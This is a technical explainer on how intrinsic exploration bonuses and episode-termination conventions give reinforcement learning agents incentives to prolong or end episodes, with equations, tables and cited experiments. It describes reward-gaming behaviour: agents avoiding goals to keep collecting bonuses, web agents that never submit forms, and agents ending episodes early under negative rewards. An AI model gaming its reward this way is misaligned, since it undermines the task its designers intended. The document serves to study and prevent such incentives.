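# How intrinsic rewards make reinforcement learning agents avoid or seek the end of an episode

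## How the end of an episode enters the agent's calculation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring high rewards. Training is usually divided into episodes, such as one play of a video game or one trip through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. When the task itself rarely gives a reward, researchers often add a second reward that the program computes for itself, for example for reaching a place it has seldom seen. This encourages the program to explore, but it also changes how much the program gains or loses when an episode ends. An extra reward that is positive at every step favors long episodes, because they collect more of it, while one that is negative at every step favors short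 episodes. Both effects follow from a convention about the last step of an episode.

### Rewards, returns and values

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state s (such as the position of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen), takes an action, and receives a reward r and the next state s′. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

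What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the agent's average return if it starts in s and follows its policy. One policy is better than another if it gives higher values.

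An agent rarely waits for the whole return before it learns. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows (the Bellman equation), so the agent can correct its estimate after every step. It computes a target, r + γV(s′), and moves V(s) a small fraction of the way towards it. If V(s) is 2, the reward is 0, V(s′) is 3 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, and an agent that closes a tenth of the gap raises V(s) to 2.097. When the agent uses its own estimate V(s′) in place of rewards it has not yet seen, this is called bootstrapping.

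### Rewards from the task and rewards from the agent

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. An extrinsic reward comes from the environment and is specific to it, like the score in a game. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is one the agent generates itself. An agent can maximise the sum of the two, or the bonus alone, as their agents did in 54 environments.

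The simplest bonus counts visits. A standard form is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s and β is a scale that the designer picks. With β = 1 the first visit to a state pays 1, the hundredth pays 0.1 and the ten-thousandth pays 0.01. Counting works in a small maze. It works badly on a game screen, where almost no picture ever recurs exactly, and there a prediction error can stand in for the count. In the version that Burda and colleagues used, one neural network φ condenses each observation x into a list of features, and another network f guesses the features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The bonus is the squared distance between guess and outcome:

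‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

This number is large where the agent has spent little time or where the environment behaves in complicated ways, and it tends to fall as f learns. Neither bonus can be negative.

### What the done signal does

The bootstrapping target needs an amendment for the last step, because after it there is no next state in the same episode. The environment therefore sends a flag with every step, the done signal, which is 0 while the episode runs and 1 when it has ended. The target becomes

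r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

When done = 0, this is the ordinary target. When done = 1, the factor (1 − done) makes the second term zero, so the target is just r. The last reward still counts, but everything after it is treated as worth zero, regardless of the agent's value estimate for s′.

This formula thus has no separate penalty for dying in a game. The agent only forgoes the rewards it would have received by carrying on. Ending the episode loses 1 if carrying on would have been worth +1, and gains 1 if carrying on would have been worth −1.

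Setting the value after the final step to zero is equivalent to assuming that the agent then enters an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and every reward is zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. If Vₐ is the value of that state, the Bellman equation gives Vₐ = 0 + γVₐ, so (1 − γ)Vₐ = 0, and since γ is below 1, Vₐ must be 0. The ordinary target, without any flag, is then r + γ × 0 = r, which is exactly what the done signal produces.

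Valuing the end of an episode at zero is a choice. If the absorbing state gave a reward of k at every step, ending an episode would be worth k/(1 − γ) instead. Kostrikov and colleagues let their agent learn such a reward from demonstrations. In almost all other code, k is zero, though this is usually not stated.

### Termination, truncation and continuation

So far, "the end of an episode" has meant termination, which is an end that belongs to the task, such as death, game over or arrival at the goal. Many episodes end by truncation instead, which happens when they reach a time limit set by the experimenter, even though the world could have gone on. For example, a robot may still be walking when its episode is truncated.

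Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that terminations and time limits need different targets. At a termination, the target is r. At a time limit that exists only to give the agent more varied practice, the learner should still bootstrap from the last state it saw, using the target r + γV(s′). If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the same state receives the target r on some visits and r + γV(s′) on others, and its estimated value drifts to an average of the two that is correct for neither case.

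They showed the consequence in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move had a reward of -1, and they cut every episode off after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-offs as terminations learned to head for whichever goal was closer. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-offs instead learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited, although it never trained for more than three steps at a time. The same change let an agent trained on 200-step episodes of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, hop for at least a million steps.

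Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, for instance if the aim is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. The end is then a termination, and Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to what the agent observes. Their Hopper agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". In a longer run, it would have fallen over and ended the episode there. With the 300-step limit, falling lost it no reward, because everything after the limit counted as zero.

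A learner can also use continuation, which carries its calculation into the next episode. The state after the last step is then the start state s₀ of the next episode, and the target is r + γV(s₀). *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes tasks that call for this treatment, in which the environment resets but the rewards after the reset matter as much as those before it. An agent that dies loses the difference between the value of the state it was in and the value of the start state, which may be large or close to zero. Burda and colleagues chose continuation for their curiosity bonus.

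| Treatment | Target at the last step | What the calculation assumes comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | r | zero reward for ever |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) | the same episode, as if nobody had stopped it |
| Continuation | r + γV(s₀) | a new episode from the start state |

Continuation and termination can describe the same events, in which a game ends and restarts, with different discount factors at the terminal state. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes a formulation that joins all episodes into one endless stream, where each terminal state leads to a start state. Setting the discount factor to zero at the terminal state gives ordinary termination, because the agent's return then excludes everything from the restart onward. Keeping the discount factor at its usual value there gives continuation, and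 the return includes what happens after the restart.

Software can report a time limit as if it were a termination. Pardo and colleagues found that the standard robot-control benchmarks of the time did this, and they had to remove a default component and alter the learning algorithm before the agent could bootstrap at a time-out. Two experiments with the same bonus and the same game may therefore give the agent different incentives to stay alive if one line of code sets the termination flag differently.

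### Adding a constant to every reward

Now add a fixed number c to every reward and ask which policies gain from it. In a task without end, the addition to the return is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

This is the same for every policy in every state, so it shifts all values equally without changing their order. The best policy therefore remains the best.

In an episode that terminates after T steps the agent receives c only T times. The sum is the endless sum minus its tail, and the tail, which starts T steps later, is worth γᵀ × c/(1 − γ). What remains is

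c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This amount depends on T, and T depends on what the agent does. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the fraction (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) rises from 1 towards 1/(1 − γ). A positive c therefore adds more to the return of a policy that makes the episode last, and a negative c subtracts less from the return of a policy that ends it soon. If chance also affects the length, the same argument holds with the average of γᵀ in place of γᵀ. De Asis and colleagues derive the same factor, with the remaining length in place of T. They conclude that a large enough constant can override the task, so that the best policy terminates as quickly as possible if the constant is subtracted and avoids termination if it is added.

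A shift that looks uniform has this effect because it adds the constant c to every reward during the episode but leaves the absorbing state's reward at zero. Each step in the episode therefore changes in value by c relative to a step in the absorbing state, which makes continuing more attractive if c is positive and less attractive if c is negative.

If γ = 0.99 and the agent's only reward is c = +0.01 or −0.01 at every step, an episode that never ends has a discounted return of c/(1 − γ), which is +1 or −1, while the state after termination has a value of 0.

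| Steps until termination | Return with c = +0.01 | Return with c = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | −0.096 |
| 100 | 0.634 | −0.634 |
| 500 | 0.993 | −0.993 |
| no end | 1.000 | −1.000 |

Half of the total accrues in the first 69 steps, and beyond a few hundred steps further survival adds almost nothing.

A bonus of c = 0.01 per step can outweigh a task reward of 0.5 because the agent collects it for as long as the episode lasts. Suppose the agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, stepping onto the goal yields 0.51, the goal reward plus one last bonus, whereas staying away forever yields 1. The agent does better by avoiding any goal whose reward is less than γc/(1 − γ), here 0.99, or 99 times the bonus. With c = −0.01, the agent can do better by dying immediately than by walking to a distant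 goal. A goal reward of 1 received on the hundredth step contributes 0.37 after discounting, but the penalties along the way add up to −0.63, for a total of about −0.26. Dying on the first step yields −0.01. Without the constant, the walk would have yielded 0.37 and immediate death 0.

Designers use the effect on purpose, commonly giving an agent −1 per step to make it hurry through a maze or +1 per step to make it keep a pole balanced. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some Atari games, including Breakout, where a longer game means more points. The agent then doesn't need information about the score, because the done signal already provides much of it.

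In an episodic task, adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent can't influence the episode's length. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) inferred reward functions for simulated aircraft from comparisons between pairs of flights. The comparisons did not determine whether the rewards should be positive or negative. In the landing task, the episode could end early, generally because the aircraft had landed, so they made all rewards negative to keep the agent from delaying. In two other tasks, where the length was fixed, they used positive rewards and called the choice arbitrary.

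A novelty bonus varies from state to state, and this variation directs exploration. But any bonus can be split into its average and the deviations from that average, and the average affects the episode's length just as c does. For a count bonus with β = 1, the average is 0.01, the figure in the table, once the agent has visited every state ten thousand times. As visits accumulate, the average keeps shrinking and the gain from a longer episode shrinks in proportion, but the gain stays positive as long as the agent receives any bonus.

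## Why bonuses that are always positive make agents prolong the episode

Most commonly used exploration bonuses are never negative. Episodic returns count everything after termination as zero, so these bonuses favor long episodes. This can help when episodes end because the agent crashes or dies, since the bonus teaches it to stay alive, which usually looks like skill. But when episodes end because the agent reaches its goal, the bonus gives it a reason to avoid the goal.

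### Why these bonuses cannot be negative

Like the prediction-error bonus, the random network distillation (RND) bonus is a squared error. RND feeds each observation to two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to reproduce the first one's output. The trained network reproduces that output poorly for observations unlike those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar place.

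Some bonuses measure novelty within a single episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses two of them, E3B and NovelD. E3B converts each observation into a feature vector φ and gives a bonus of φᵀC⁻¹φ, where the matrix C accumulates the features from earlier in the episode. An observation that resembles earlier ones gets a small bonus. NovelD rewards a rise in RND novelty from one step to the next and sets any negative difference to zero. It gives this bonus only the first time the agent visits a state in an episode.

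Entropy bonuses reward unpredictability. For discrete options, entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, which is never negative because no probability exceeds 1 and so no logarithm in the sum is positive. An agent that picks evenly among nine actions has an action entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2, and an agent that always picks the same action has an action entropy of 0. However, the entropy of a continuous quantity such as a motor's torque can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.

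Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation that follows. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It cannot be negative, because learning something never raises uncertainty on average. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose buttons select one of two digits on a display. Empowerment is one bit while the display is on and zero when it is off.

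| Bonus | Why it is never negative | What an agent maximising it does about termination |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, β/√N(s) | positive number over a square root | avoids it, less strongly as visits accumulate |
| Squared prediction error | a square | avoids it while the world stays hard to predict |
| RND | a square | avoids it while unfamiliar observations remain |
| E3B | C is positive definite, so φᵀC⁻¹φ is at least 0 | avoids it afresh in every episode, because C resets |
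| NovelD | negative differences become 0 | avoids it until the episode offers no new places |
| Entropy of actions and next states (discrete) | no probability exceeds 1 | avoids it permanently, because experience does not use up entropy |
| Empowerment | information cannot be negative | avoids it permanently, because no action has an effect after the end |

Two bonuses can both reward surprise but differ in sign. Viteri and colleagues analyse two such bonuses, −log₂ q and −q, where q is the probability the agent assigned to an observation before making it. Both are higher for less expected observations, but −log₂ q is never negative and −q is never positive. In their environment, which never ends, both bonuses lead to the same choice between exploring and playing with the display. In a task that can terminate, −log₂ q would make longer episodes worth more, while −q would make them worth less.

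### Episodes that end in failure

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a positive bonus b at every step loses up to 99b in discounted future bonuses by dying, so it learns to avoid fatal moves.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with a squared prediction error as its only reward. It learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. They suggest that an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable and stops producing reward. This explanation relies on novelty and would apply even if the return continued into the next life. Treating the return after death as zero also discourages dying, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. However, agents rewarded with +1 per step play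 Breakout well, which suggests that the zero after death can be enough by itself.

Engineers use this effect to keep robots upright. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early termination. Some skill-discovery methods shift their rewards upwards for the same purpose.

A positive bonus can also produce caution without much achievement. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had four people drive a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. The pulse wave shrinks when a person is startled or anxious. A neural network learned to predict its height, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the road, and its output became an intrinsic reward that was high in calm situations and low near walls. The learning agent received

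λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × pulse reward

in three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode with a task reward of −10.

Averaged over 10 runs, agents with a low λ reached long episodes sooner, which here means that they crashed less. But they did little of the task, and McDuff and Kapoor describe an agent that made minimal movements while staying safe. At λ = 0 the penalty of −10 has no weight, so the agent's avoidance of crashes can come only from the pulse reward. This is partly because the reward is lower near walls, and partly because it is positive, so a crash ends a steady supply of reward. A constant reward of the same average size would have measured the second effect alone. The closest comparison they ran replaced the pulse reward with one based on distance to the nearest wall, which also lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.25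 the pulse reward led to longer episodes and higher speeds than the distance reward, so the results depended on what the reward measured as well as on its being positive.

The maximum occupancy principle gives a clearer view of the survival incentive, because it removes task rewards altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should maximise the variety of its future actions and states. Each step pays, on average,

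α × (entropy of the agent's actions) + β × (entropy of the next state)

where α and β are weights. A dead agent can only stay where it is. Both entropies are then zero for ever, so death has a value of zero and anything with some variety in it is worth more. Food has no reward of its own, and the agent needs it only to keep moving.

One test of this used a grid of four rooms with a food source in each. The agent had nine possible moves, lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. With β = 0, so that only action entropy was rewarded, it roamed through all four rooms while it had energy and headed for food with almost no randomness when its energy ran low. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached a border. The agent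 kept the pole up while constantly swinging it from side to side.

For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it was alive and 0 after death. This +1 agent also kept the pole up, but held it close to vertical, the position furthest from failure. In a grid with a predator, the experimenters made the +1 agent take enough random actions that both agents survived equally long on average. Both lured the predator around an obstacle to reach the food. The entropy agent went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while the +1 agent went clockwise in up to 90 percent of cases. Both agents stayed alive because their bonuses were positive on average, but they spent the time differently because only the entropy agent's bonus varied from one living state to another.

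An agent loses its incentive to survive if the bonus no longer averages above zero. A common variant rewards entropy relative to a default policy. If the default policy picks evenly among the available actions, this variant subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from the bonus, so an agent that chooses evenly among nine actions receives ln 9 − ln 9 = 0 instead of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this removes the agent's preference for states with many actions. With no task reward and β = 0, it also removes the preference for staying alive over dying, because the most the agent can receive while alive is 0.

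Nor does a positive bonus always produce the longest life. When they made half of the cart's track unreliable and set β above zero, the agent spent more time in the unreliable half, where the next state was harder to predict, and its life expectancy could fall considerably. An agent that receives b per step and dies with probability p at each step has a value of

V = b/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of b per step has an expected discounted sum of 100b if the agent never dies, and about 50b if it has a 1% chance of dying at each step. A place that dangerous is therefore still attractive if it gives twice the bonus of a safe one.

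### Episodes that end in success

Now let the goal pay 1 and end the episode, and let every step pay b, including the step onto the goal. An agent standing next to the goal receives 1 + b if it enters at once. If it waits for one step and then enters, it receives b now and 1 + b a step later, for a total of b + γ(1 + b). Waiting is better when

b + γ(1 + b) > 1 + b

Subtracting b from both sides leaves γ(1 + b) > 1, and therefore

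b > (1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.0101, and at γ = 0.999 it is about 0.0010. Waiting postpones the goal, which reduces its value by about 1 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second, and a bonus only has to make up for that loss. If b stays constant, the agent faces the same choice after every wait and never enters, which is why the earlier comparison with staying away forever gives the same threshold.

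Rewards other than novelty bonuses can also make agents prolong the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents trained with always-positive imitation rewards can loop instead of finishing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes web agents that receive a reward for each step and keep filling in form fields without submitting the form.

Experiments with novelty bonuses have had mixed results. Pathak and colleagues placed a curious agent in a maze in the game Doom, where the episode ended when the agent found a vest, which gave a reward of +1, or after 2,100 steps. The agent learned to reach the vest every time from a starting room 270 steps away, and in two thirds of its runs from a room 350 steps away. Without the curiosity bonus, the same learner failed from both rooms. The bonus was based on prediction error, which had probably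 shrunk by the time the agent had seen the same rooms many times, so the agent had little to gain by staying. They also replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers, which do not shrink, and none of those agents reached the vest. This is consistent with agents delaying the end of the episode to collect more bonuses, but does not confirm it, because random numbers also give the agent no guidance towards distant rooms.

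In a more recent test by Malegaonkar and colleagues, an agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal that gives a reward of 1, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. An episode lasts at most 128 steps and γ is 0.995, so the delay threshold is about 0.0050. One version of the task also gave a reward of 0.00078 each time the agent returned to a tile it had already visited. An agent that could reach the goal reliably would have no reason to delay, since collecting this reward forever would yield only 0.156. Even so, the success rates of five networks with memory, each trained 10 times, fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. The threshold applies to agents that know how to reach the goal. For an agent that seldom reaches it, the small reward is certain and the large one is unlikely, so rewards well below the threshold can divert it.

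That reward came from the environment, and adding a novelty bonus reversed the damage. With E3B, one network's success rate rose from 0.02 to 0.62. In another version of the task, with a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, the E3B bonus averaged about 0.020 per step, or 2.6 times the penalty. This is four times the delay threshold, yet the same network still had a success rate of 0.58. The E3B bonus shrinks during an episode as the tiles become familiar, so the bonus available next to the goal was probably well below the average. The success rate also counts any arrival within 128 steps, so it would not reveal a delay of a few dozen steps. Raising the weight of E3B from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero in both networks tested. The delay argument predicts this result for a large bonus, but each network was trained only once at this weight, and a bonus that large could also have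 kept the agents from learning the path.

### When a shrinking bonus solves the problem

Take a count bonus of b = 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the spot next to the goal. Ordinary value learning treats the current bonus as permanent, so the agent stops gaining from delay once 0.1/√N falls below (1 − γ)/γ, which happens at

N = (0.1γ/(1 − γ))²

| γ | Waiting pays if b exceeds | Visits until 0.1/√N falls below this |
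|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | none, since even the first visit pays only 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | about 98 |
| 0.995 | 0.0050 | about 396 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | about 9,980 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in one state loses its incentive to delay the end of the episode after 98 steps, possibly within a single episode. If it instead wanders among 1,000 states within easy reach of the goal, it can collect worthwhile bonuses for about 98,000 steps. At γ = 0.999, it can do so for about 10 million steps, half of the 20 million for which Malegaonkar and colleagues trained their agents. Making the bonus ten times larger makes the incentive last a hundred times as long in each case.

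A shrinking bonus therefore eventually stops causing delay, provided that training continues well past this point and the agent still tries the goal occasionally, so that its value estimates can adjust. If training stops earlier, the results will show a failure that more training would have removed. Without discounting (γ = 1), the threshold is zero. A count bonus never reaches zero, so delaying would always increase the agent's return.

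Other bonuses do not shrink over training. E3B starts each episode with an empty memory, so even a fully trained agent has a reason to explore its surroundings before it enters the goal. Prediction errors persist wherever the environment is random, because a network cannot learn to predict random outcomes. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such persistent bonuses can bias the trained policy away from the best one. Rescaling can also help sustain a bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which cancels part of the decline if the bonus and its spread shrink together.

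Designers can instead reduce the bonus on a schedule. McDuff and Kapoor set λ to 1 − 1/n in the nth episode, so the pulse reward had all of the weight in the first episode and less than 2 percent by episode 95. The car's episodes lasted longer with this schedule than with a fixed λ of 0.25. Its early training had taught it not to crash, and the −10 penalty for collisions still discouraged crashing.

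Without such a penalty, an agent can lose the skill when the bonus disappears. Pathak and colleagues took the Mario agent trained on the first level and continued training it on the third, again with curiosity as its only reward. It could not get past a difficult point, and as the part before that point became predictable, the bonus dropped to almost zero. The extra training reduced its average distance from 319 to 97. The agent had avoided enemies only because surviving brought more bonus, so once the bonus was nearly gone, dying barely reduced its reward.

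### Time limits and low discount factors

A time limit caps the delay but doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the limit is part of the task, the agent observes how much time remains, and b is above (1 − γ)/γ. Waiting another step before entering the goal still increases the return, but on the last step, entering gives 1 + b and missing the goal gives only b. The best policy is to wait beside the goal and enter at the last moment, much as the Hopper agent of Pardo and colleagues threw itself forward just before its limit. An agent that cannot observe the time may wait too long and miss the goal. If the learner bootstraps at the limit, it estimates returns as though the episode would continue, and its best policy is never to enter. When the limit counts as a termination, it also weakens the incentive to survive, because an agent with five steps left can lose at most five bonuses by dying.

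With a low discount factor, future bonuses hardly count. At γ = 0.5, waiting gives a higher return only if the bonus is larger than the goal's reward of 1. At γ = 0, as Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the return is just the next reward, so the agent takes the goal immediately and also has no reason to avoid death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw the effect of the discount factor on survival when they made one of their four rooms noisy, so that moves there had random results. The noise attracted agents rewarded for the entropy of the next state, but it also made food hard to reach reliably. Agents with higher discount factors spent less time in the room.

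Lowering γ is a poor way to stop an agent from delaying the goal, because it also discounts the goal's reward. In the Doom maze, the vest is 270 steps away, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would value the reward of 1 at less than a trillionth at the start.

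## Why negative bonuses make agents end the episode

An agent whose bonus is negative at every step gains by ending the episode, because it then stops receiving negative rewards. If the bonus is its only reward, its best policy is to end the episode as soon as it can.

If there is also a task reward, the agent's choice depends on how far away that reward is. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and the agent can die at any moment. Walking to the goal is better than dying on the next step only if the goal is within a certain distance.

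| Bonus per step | Farthest goal worth walking to |
|---|---|
| −0.001 | 240 steps |
| −0.01 | 70 steps |
| −0.1 | 10 steps |

These distances apply to an agent that has already learned about the goal's reward. An agent that has never reached the goal has received only penalties, so it estimates a higher return from dying than from continuing, even when the goal is close.

Nobody would choose such a bonus to encourage exploration, but a bonus can become negative without the designer noticing.

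### Logarithms of probabilities

Some agents receive a reward for predictable observations. SMiRL (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) fits a probability distribution to the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. The reward is log p, where p is the probability of the newest state under that distribution. For discrete states p is at most 1, so log p is at most 0. If the state is a board of 200 cells and the model gives each cell's actual content a probability of 0.99, the reward is 200 × ln 0.99, or about −2, so even a very familiar board gets a negative reward. The skill-discovery method DIAYN also uses a log-probability as a reward, but adds a baseline to offset it.

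A bonus for surprise has the opposite sign, −log p, which is never negative for discrete observations. For a continuous observation such as a joint angle, however, p is a probability density, which can exceed 1. If the agent predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bonus for observing x is

−ln p(x) = (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative whenever σ is below about 0.4. At σ = 0.1 it is −1.38, which is the agent's bonus for a perfectly predicted step. The bonus is still negative for any error smaller than about 0.17, and it averages −0.88 if σ matches the actual spread of the errors. If the agent predicts ten independent quantities, each with σ = 0.1, its bonus for a perfectly predicted step is −13.8.

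The sign depends on the units. A σ of 0.1 metres is 10 centimetres, and in centimetres the second term is +3.22. Changing the units adds the same constant to every step, so it leaves the ranking of observations by surprise unchanged but reverses the agent's incentive to keep the episode going.

Burda and colleagues define their curiosity bonus as −log p, but the squared error they use corresponds to a Gaussian with fixed variance. The squared error omits the constant term in that Gaussian's −log p, so it is never negative.

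An entropy bonus can cause the same problem when actions are continuous, because the entropy can be negative. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm for robot control, adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward. An agent that picks actions uniformly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If the range is −0.1 to 0.1, the density is 5 and the entropy is −1.61. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) points out that an agent with negative entropy tends to end the episode early even when staying alive would be best.

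The bonus can also change sign during training. SAC usually adjusts α to bring the entropy to a target. Yu and colleagues set this target to −1.609 per action dimension for a simulated walking robot, so the bonus starts positive and becomes negative as the robot's movements become more precise. By then α has usually shrunk, which limits the effect.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring means subtracting the average bonus from every bonus. If the bonuses for visiting three places are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, centring changes them to −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The agent now receives a penalty for visiting the most familiar place, although nothing about that place has changed.

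Suppose an agent must cross familiar ground for 10 steps, receiving −0.2 at each, to reach an area that gives +0.2 per step. With γ = 0.99, it must spend at least 10 steps in the new area before the trip is better than dying on the first step. With the original bonuses, every step of the trip would have given a positive reward.

Using a running average can partly correct the problem. If an agent keeps dying in familiar states, almost all its raw bonuses are soon 0.2. The running average then falls towards 0.2, so the centred bonus rises towards zero and the incentive to die fades.

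Yu and colleagues recommend centring entropy bonuses that are too positive. Centring removes the bonus's average effect on episode length, but it also makes the bonus negative in states where it was below average.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, let the designer set this shift. Their agent stores observations from the current episode, and a neural network estimates whether it could have reached the current observation from a stored one within a few steps. The resulting score C is near 1 for familiar places and near 0 for new ones, and the bonus is

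α(β − C)

With β = 0.5 the bonus runs from −0.5α to +0.5α, and with β = 1 it runs from 0 to α. Savinov and colleagues note that β can make episodes shorter or longer. They found that 0.5 works well when all episodes have the same length, and they prefer 1 when the length can vary.

Dividing rewards by a standard deviation doesn't change their signs, because a standard deviation is positive. Burda and colleagues did this with a running estimate of the standard deviation of the return. Dividing 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.2 gives 1, 2 and 3. Programmers use "normalisation" both for this and for subtracting the mean before dividing, which would turn the same rewards into −1, 0 and 1.

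Burda and colleagues did subtract the mean when they normalised advantages. An action's advantage is its return minus the average return from the same state. Suppose an agent can die now and collect one bonus of 1, or survive for four steps and collect four such bonuses. Ignoring discounting, the returns are 1 and 4. Subtracting the same number from both advantages leaves survival ahead by 3. But subtracting 2 from every reward turns the returns into −1 and −4, which puts dying ahead by 3. Centring rewards lowers the return more for a longer life because it subtracts once per step, while normalising advantages subtracts only once per action, after the returns are known.

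### Rewards for improvement

A bonus can also reward learning progress, meaning an improvement in the agent's predictions. One version, in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), compares the current prediction model with an earlier copy of itself:

η(log p_new − log p_old)

Here η is a positive scale, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two models assign to what just happened. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the bonus is +0.69η. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the bonus is −0.69η. The probability can fall when a network trains on new rooms and its predictions for old ones get worse. The agent then receives a negative bonus for returning to the old rooms until the network has relearned them.

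This source of negative bonuses is probably weaker than the others. Once a model stops changing, both probabilities are equal and the bonus is zero, so the agent has no steady loss to avoid by ending the episode.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves results about how the sign of the reward affects ideal agents. These agents maximise expected future reward but need more computation than any real computer could perform. At each step, the agent acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

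The probabilities of the possible percepts normally add up to 1. Martin and colleagues allow them to add up to less, and interpret the missing part as the probability of death. If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the agent dies with probability 0.1. Death means the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

To compute an action's value, the agent multiplies the worth of each percept, including the future that follows it, by its probability and adds the results. If the two percepts are worth 10 and 20, the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 12. The missing 0.1 contributes nothing, just as if the agent had entered a state worth zero. By Theorem 5, every policy has the same value in an environment with missing probability as in one where that probability is instead the chance of entering a death state with zero reward forever.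 The done signal implies the same absorbing state, but here nobody has set a flag or chosen a value for death.

Two further theorems apply to an agent that has an exact model of its environment, provided that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- **Theorem 7.** If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
- **Theorem 8.** If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one exists.

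Both proofs compare the value of the alternatives with zero, the value of certain death. When no reward is negative, any action with a nonzero value has a positive value, so the agent prefers it to death. When all rewards are negative, every action that may leave the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent prefers death.

Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, because death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the best when they lie between −1 and 0. This shift would not affect the agent's behaviour in standard theory, where the probabilities add up to 1.

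The theorems do not cover rewards of mixed sign, but the same calculation applies. The agent chooses an action that is certain to end the episode if every alternative has a negative value. A few negative bonuses do not lead it to end the episode if later positive ones outweigh them.

Martin and colleagues also study AIXI, an ideal agent that must learn how its environment works. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. In the long run, the probability it assigns to dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero, even if the danger is real. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the environment restarts after each death, so the learner can record thousands of deaths.

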